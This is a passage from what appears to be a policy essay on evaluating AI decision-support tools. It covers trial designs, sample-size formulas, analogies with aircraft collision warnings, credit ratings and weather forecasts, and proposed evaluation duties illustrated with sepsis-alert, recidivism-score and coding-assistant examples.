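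A log can't show that the tool caused a change in outcomes. The first judgments may also be unrepresentative, because a doctor who knows that advice is coming may take less care over the first answer. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people who commit to an answer may then stick to it. They also point out that in many workplaces nobody makes an independent judgment before seeing the AI's output. Outcomes that nobody can see will also be missing from the log.

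A silent trial, like the one at Mass General Brigham, takes more work because the deployer has to connect the software to live cases. It measures how accurate the advice is on local cases and how well staff do without it, before any bad advice can reach them. Since staff don't see the alerts, the alerts can't trigger treatment that prevents the predicted event, though ordinary care may still prevent it. The hospital also has to decide beforehand what to do if a hidden alert suggests that a patient is in immediate danger.

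But a silent trial can't show how people respond to the advice. A hospital could predict team accuracy by using another hospital's *r*₁ and *r*₀ in the formula, but its own staff might behave differently.

To measure the response, a deployer can randomise the display, so that the software runs on every case but staff see its output in only half of them. Cusacovich and colleagues used this design. The number of cases it needs depends mostly on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two accuracies, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

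*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

At the hospital where advice raises accuracy from 80% to 88.5%, this gives 285 cases per group, or 570 in total. At the hospital where advice lowers accuracy to 75.5%, the difference is smaller, so each group needs about 1,340 cases. A small trial could detect the benefit at one hospital and miss the harm at the other. Detecting a difference in rare outcomes such as deaths takes far more cases, as the Penda researchers found.

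Randomly showing or hiding advice in each case has limits. A doctor who learns something from the advice may use it later with a patient whose advice is hidden, which makes the tool look less useful than it is. The numbers of cases with and without advice can also be uneven. One of the Madrid physicians had 15 consultations with suggestions and five without, because the researchers hadn't balanced the numbers for each physician. The design also doesn't suit a tool that changes how a whole ward works, such as an alarm that summons a team.

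For such tools, researchers can run a cluster trial, which randomises whole groups, such as all of a clinician's patients, a ward or a hospital. This is usually the most expensive design, because cases within a group tend to resemble one another and each one adds less information. The required number of cases grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* is the share of the variation in results that lies between groups. If *ρ* is 0.02 and each clinician sees 50 patients, the factor is 1.98, and the 570 cases become about 1,130. If researchers randomise hospitals with 500 patients each, they need about 6,260 cases. That is only about 13 hospitals, few enough for one unusual hospital to distort the result.

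A cluster trial can show whether patients do better when their hospital uses a tool, but not why. If it finds no benefit, the researchers need a log of advice and decisions to tell whether the advice was wrong or the staff ignored it. The result also applies only to the version they tested. If the developer later updates the model, the accuracy of the advice may change, and the hospital may not notice unless someone there is still comparing the advice with what happens to patients.

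## What evaluation duties should apply whatever the system is called?

Aircraft collision warnings, credit ratings and weather forecasts are all nominally advice. People still measure how well all three perform, and for the first two they are expected to by law or an official standard.

### Aircraft collision warnings

Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which tracks other aircraft through their transponders. If another aircraft comes too close, TCAS issues a "traffic advisory", alerting the pilots to look for it. If the danger grows, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb or descend. At cruising height, this instruction comes up to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. When both have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one instructs its crew to climb and the other to descend.

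The name hasn't led to light regulation. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, specifies which versions airlines should fit and which certification standards it accepts. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, describes an early test that was in effect a silent trial. Two Boeing 727s flew scheduled routes with the TCAS display hidden from the pilots and visible only to trained observers.

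The usual measure of safety is the risk ratio, the risk of collision with the system divided by the risk without it. A recent study put the ratio for the current TCAS logic at 4.9%, about a twentyfold reduction in risk. The ratio includes both collisions that the system fails to prevent and collisions that it causes. For example, if TCAS failed to prevent 30 of the 1,000 collisions that would happen without it and caused 19 new ones (a hypothetical split), the ratio would be 49 in 1,000, or 4.9%. The study's figure comes from models, because collisions are too rare to count, and it leaves out faults such as poor tracking.

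EUROCONTROL also measures how pilots respond to advisories, which it considers the most important single influence on how well TCAS works. In a study of radar data, pilots were following 55% of initial resolution advisories correctly after eight seconds. In the other cases they responded too weakly, too strongly or in the wrong direction. Radar is less precise than an aircraft's own recorders, so IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends that airlines use flight data to monitor these events and follow them up.

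An accident on 1 July 2002 shows why the status of advice has to be clear. A Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing all 71 people on the two aircraft. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reconstructs the last minute. A controller in Zurich, working alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS advised the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS said to climb, but the crew kept following the controller, and the aircraft collided 36 seconds after the advisories.

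Both crews did what their companies had trained them to do. The Tupolev's manual put the controller's instructions first, and the TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a "backup" to air traffic control. According to the BFU, the German accident investigators, simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed their first advisories accurately. The advisories were good, but the industry hadn't made their authority clear to everyone. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in much the same way 17 months before Überlingen. Japan's recommendations to the international aviation regulator came out a few weeks after Überlingen, too late to help prevent the collision, and that delay is a good reason to report near misses quickly.

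The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction.

This is also where the comparison fails, because a resolution advisory is effectively an order. TCAS therefore isn't evidence that regulators will insist on measuring advice that people may reject. A closer match is the short-term conflict alert, which warns a ground controller that two aircraft are getting too close and leaves the solution to the controller. EUROCONTROL describes TCAS as fully standardised and the conflict alert as not standardised, so aviation, too, has looser rules where a person decides. But after Überlingen, the BFU recommended that Switzerland set minimum requirements for conflict alerts.

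### Credit ratings

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors may ignore it, and rating agencies long argued in US courts that ratings were opinions, which the law protects as free speech. Congress took a different view in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis. In findings printed with the U.S. Code's *§ 78o–8*, it called the agencies' work "fundamentally commercial in character" and said that inaccurate ratings of structured products, such as bonds built from pools of mortgages, had contributed to the crisis.

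The U.S. Code's *§ 78o–7* requires registered credit rating agencies to publish statistics on how their ratings have performed over short, medium and long periods. The basic duty dates from 2006. Dodd-Frank later strengthened the rules, and in 2014 the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, amended what agencies must disclose. Agencies must also define each rating symbol and use it consistently. A similar rule for COMPAS would require its developer to explain what a score of 8 means.

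The same statute forbids the SEC from regulating "the substance of credit ratings" or the methods behind them. But the SEC can suspend or revoke an agency's registration for a class of securities if the agency lacks the resources to rate them with integrity. In deciding this, the SEC must consider whether the agency's ratings have been inaccurate over a sustained period. The statute is therefore a precedent for requiring advisers to publish a track record without controlling their advice.

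Published statistics can still provide very little information. Japan Credit Rating Agency's *Exhibit 1. Credit ratings performance measurement statistics* (2025) covers financial institutions over one year, starting with seven AAA ratings and four AA+ ratings. If none of seven borrowers defaults in a year, the true yearly default rate could be as high as 35% at the usual 95% confidence level. A small hospital that publishes its sepsis alert's results would have the same problem.

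The comparison with AI advice fails in other ways too. A default is usually easy to see, but nobody can see what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Agencies choose to register because some investors and rules favour registered agencies, while a developer of decision support has no similar reason to register unless hospitals or insurers begin to ask for it. The comparison does hold for track records, since a good record on company bonds would have been little guide to the newer mortgage products, just as a model's record on one task is little guide to the next.

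### Weather forecasts

In 1884 John Finley of the US Army's weather service made 2,803 forecasts of whether a tornado would strike a given area. He was right 96.6% of the time. Critics pointed out that he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had never forecast a tornado. Meteorologists have worked on fairer scores ever since.

One that they still use is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed in 1950. For each forecast, take the probability *p* and subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't. Then square the result and average over all forecasts:

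Brier score = average of (*p* − outcome)²

On the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of a 70% chance of rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. In a place where it rains on 30% of days, saying "30%" every day scores 0.21 on average, so a forecaster who can't beat 0.21 adds nothing to the base rate. An accuracy claim for a sepsis alert or a recidivism score needs the same sort of baseline, such as the two-factor formula that matched the accuracy of COMPAS.

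Weather services routinely score their forecasts, even though people are free to ignore them. Forecasts are much easier to score than sepsis predictions, because acting on a forecast doesn't change whether it rains, whereas treatment can prevent sepsis. The forecaster also knows the next day whether the forecast was right. Weather services do most of this scoring as good professional practice, and private weather apps generally don't have to publish their scores.

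### Proposals for grading the duties

In 2014, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published a scale that places medical software in one of four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV, according to how serious the patient's condition is and what its output is for.

| Patient's condition | Informs care | Drives care | Treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
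| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Not serious | I | I | II |

Software "informs" care if it sets out options or gathers information, and it "drives" care if it guides the next step, for instance by spotting early signs of a disease. A sepsis alert drives care in a critical condition, so it belongs in category III. A developer could seek category II by calling the alert merely informative, but that would lower it by only one step and wouldn't take it off the scale. The IMDRF left each country to decide what duties go with each category. The scale doesn't include how hard errors are to catch, so a third dimension for this would be useful.

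Green wants government agencies to show that human oversight of a tool works before they adopt it, and to submit their justification to democratic review. An agency can test oversight before using the tool for real decisions by giving its own staff past cases, some with wrong advice.

Public registers rely on disclosure. Amsterdam and Helsinki launched registers of their algorithms in 2020, and the EU's AI Act sets up a database of high-risk systems. The Commission wants to drop the entries for systems that developers declare exempt, which are the ones outsiders would most want to check. Registers mostly describe what a system does and the safeguards around it. As the Dutch example of Avola showed, an entry can include all this and still omit how often the system is wrong.

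### A minimum list

Seven duties could apply to any system whose advice affects important decisions. Existing law imposes parts of most of them, but usually only in one field or on systems classed as high-risk. The inferences in the last column are based on the evidence and go beyond the laws and proposals beside them.

| Duty | Closest existing law | Who proposes something similar | Inference from the evidence |
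|---|---|---|---|
| State the intended use and accuracy | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | FDA guidance, for exempt software | Give a baseline and say what counted as a correct answer |
| Validate locally | California's SB 36, for pretrial scores | Joint Commission, Reason Foundation | Repeat after any important update |
| Log advice, decisions and outcomes | EU AI Act, for the system's operation | Gottlieb, for evidence from real clinics | Link all three for each case, or for a random sample |
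| Check how people rely on the advice | None that covers advice in general | Green | Test whether people can tell good advice from bad |
| Name someone to review the results | EU AI Act, for overseeing the system | Joint Commission | Let that person suspend the system |
| Publish the results | US credit rating law, First Step Act | Supporters of public registers | Publish error rates as well as descriptions |
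| Reclassify the system if people stop checking | None | *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, on missing overrides | Watch checking time too, and start with a review |

The first duty, to state an accuracy claim that can be tested, takes the least work. To use an invented example, a hospital could test the claim that software flags 60% of sepsis cases at least two hours before treatment begins, and that 15% of its alerts are right. The phrase "early detection of sepsis" doesn't state how accurate the software is. For a general-purpose assistant, the claim would cover the particular job a company sells it for.

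The last duty needs care, because people also stop overriding a system when it is nearly always right. Its measured error rate helps to separate the two cases. People can only correct wrong advice by departing from it, so

share of errors caught ≤ override rate / error rate

If advice is wrong in 10% of cases and staff override it in 2%, they catch at most a fifth of the errors. If the advice is wrong in only 2% of cases, they could catch all the errors at the same override rate. These are upper limits, since some overrides will be mistakes.

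Checking time is a cruder signal. If reading a résumé takes at least a minute and recruiters typically accept the software's rejection after four seconds, they aren't reading the résumés. Either signal should trigger a review within a fixed period. If the review finds that people have mostly stopped checking, the system should be subject to the duties that apply to automated decisions. This would have a similar effect to *SCHUFA*, but without waiting for a lawsuit.

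### Who does what

The developer should state what the system is for and how accurate it is, because only the developer knows how it built and tested the system. It should also build in logging and a silent mode, tell customers about updates that could change the results, and correct errors that customers report.

Most of the other duties belong to the deployer, which has the local cases and controls how its staff work. It should choose someone whose bonus and reputation don't depend on the system to review the results. The developer can publish results across its customers, and a public agency that deploys the system should publish its own.

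Users have the lightest duties. They should use their judgment, report errors and sometimes record their own opinion before they see the system's advice. A nurse can't work out an alert's error rate from one shift, even if a contract makes the nurse "responsible for accuracy". A private person who asks a chatbot for a recipe has no duty to record anything.

### A sepsis alert

A hospital needs the whole list here, because the stakes are high and the patients whom the software misses are hard to find. Before switching on the alert, the hospital would run it silently and compare the results with the developer's claim. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, it needs

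*n* = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.1² ≈ 92 patients with sepsis.

If 7% of hospitalizations involve sepsis, as at Michigan, that means about 1,300 hospitalizations. The hospital should decide in advance what result would make it reject the software, because a poor result is much easier to excuse after staff have spent months installing the alert.

Once the alert system is live, the hospital would log each alert, what the staff did and whether the patient had sepsis. It would also check a sample of patients who got no alert. To find out whether the system saves lives, the hospital would also need to compare groups. A named doctor or nurse would review the figures every month, say, and after each update.

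The Überlingen collision suggests that the hospital should also write down what a nurse may do when the alert, the protocol and the patient's condition call for different actions. Adam Hart had to settle this in an argument beside a patient. If a nurse needs a superior's permission to depart from the alert, the hospital shouldn't call the alert advisory.

### A recidivism score

For a score like COMPAS, the developer would state the outcome it predicts (for instance, a new arrest within two years) and how many people with each score were arrested in its own study. The state's corrections department would then check those figures against local records. Congress already requires a yearly check of this kind for PATTERN. A check like this in Wisconsin would have given the judge in *Loomis* local arrest figures for each score, instead of a warning that none existed.

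The department should also have someone recalculate a sample of scores from the original answers, using separately written code. This takes little time and would probably have exposed OXREC's swapped formulas within weeks. Outcomes take years to arrive, so until then the reviewer can look for sudden changes in the answers or scores. Results for people in prison will be missing, and the department should say so when it publishes accuracy and error rates for each group.

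Counting overrides doesn't work well in court, because a score of 8 isn't a proposed sentence that the judge can accept or reject. A better check is to compare decisions made with and without the score, as the Dane County trial did. The review should start if sentences follow the scores more closely over the years. Someone in the department or the court's administration should do it, because a sentencing judge sees too few outcomes and has no time to study them.

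### A coding assistant

The duties for a coding assistant depend on what someone uses it for.

| Use | If the code is wrong | How anyone would notice | Duties that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A script for a single chart | Someone loses a few minutes | The chart fails or looks odd | Developer's stated limits, user's own check |
| Discount rules for a shop | Customers pay the wrong price | Tests, code review, complaints | Also a log of bugs and a review of some changes |
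| An agent that updates a payment system | Money or card details go missing | Possibly nobody does for months | Nearly the whole list |

A validation study for the chart would cost far more than it could save. The shop already has most of the log, because programmers' tools record each change and who approved it. It only has to mark which changes came from AI and trace later bugs to the changes that caused them. It can then see whether AI-written changes cause more bugs than others of the same kind.

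For the payment system, the company should also test its reviewers. It could plant 20 known bugs in practice changes and count how many the reviewers find. If they find six, the approval step catches about 30% of such bugs, and the company needs better tests or fewer permissions for the agent. The results could stay inside the company or go to its auditors, since publishing a list of weaknesses would help attackers. The review should start automatically when the company lets an agent release code without approval, because the agent's output is then no longer advice.

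### Would the list work in practice?

Deployers can keep evaluation manageable by checking a sample of cases. Suppose an expert spends 15 minutes on each of 200 randomly chosen cases. That takes 50 hours and is enough to measure an error rate of about 10% to within roughly four percentage points. This is a small amount of work for a hospital group or a state, but too much for a low-stakes tool. Finding rare but terrible errors takes many more cases, so prompt incident reports are more useful than a sample for those errors.

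Small deployers may lack both the staff and the cases to evaluate a system. A hospital with 2,000 admissions a year would need about eight months to collect the 1,300 hospitalizations in the sepsis example. If it accepted a margin of 20 points instead of 10, it would need only about 23 patients with sepsis, which would take about two months. The estimate would be rough, but it would distinguish a sensitivity of 80% from the 33% that the Michigan team found. Developers could supply the software for the analysis, and similar hospitals could pool their results, as long as each one also checks its own figures, because pooled results could hide a hospital where the alert fails.

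The log creates a privacy risk because it combines advice with medical or criminal records. The deployer usually holds these records already, so it can join them internally, publish only totals, leave out very small groups and delete the joined file when the law allows. Staff also have a privacy interest. A hospital that times how long each nurse looks at an alert could use the data to punish nurses, who would soon learn to leave the screen open. A sensible model is the international aviation standard that requires airlines' flight data analysis to be non-punitive. Reviewing teams instead of individuals would also help, though it could hide one person who never checks anything.

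Box-ticking is the hardest problem to solve. A deployer could comply on paper by running a poor test, appointing a reviewer with no time and publishing a report that nobody can interpret. Aviation has had a similar problem. *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), from CANSO, the trade association for air traffic control providers, reports an industry consensus that counting non-compliance doesn't fully capture how safe the system is. It calls for measures of the risk of dangerous encounters. The equivalent for AI advice is to ask a hospital for its model's error rates and effects on decisions, not just whether the hospital has evaluated it.

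Outsiders also need to be able to repeat the calculations, since outside reviewers found the errors in PATTERN and OXREC. They should choose which cases they examine, because staff who know that rare overrides trigger a review could start overriding harmless advice to raise their override rate. These duties don't force a deployer to give up a tool that performs badly. For high-stakes systems, a regulator or an accrediting body would need a power like the SEC's to act when advice stays inaccurate for too long.
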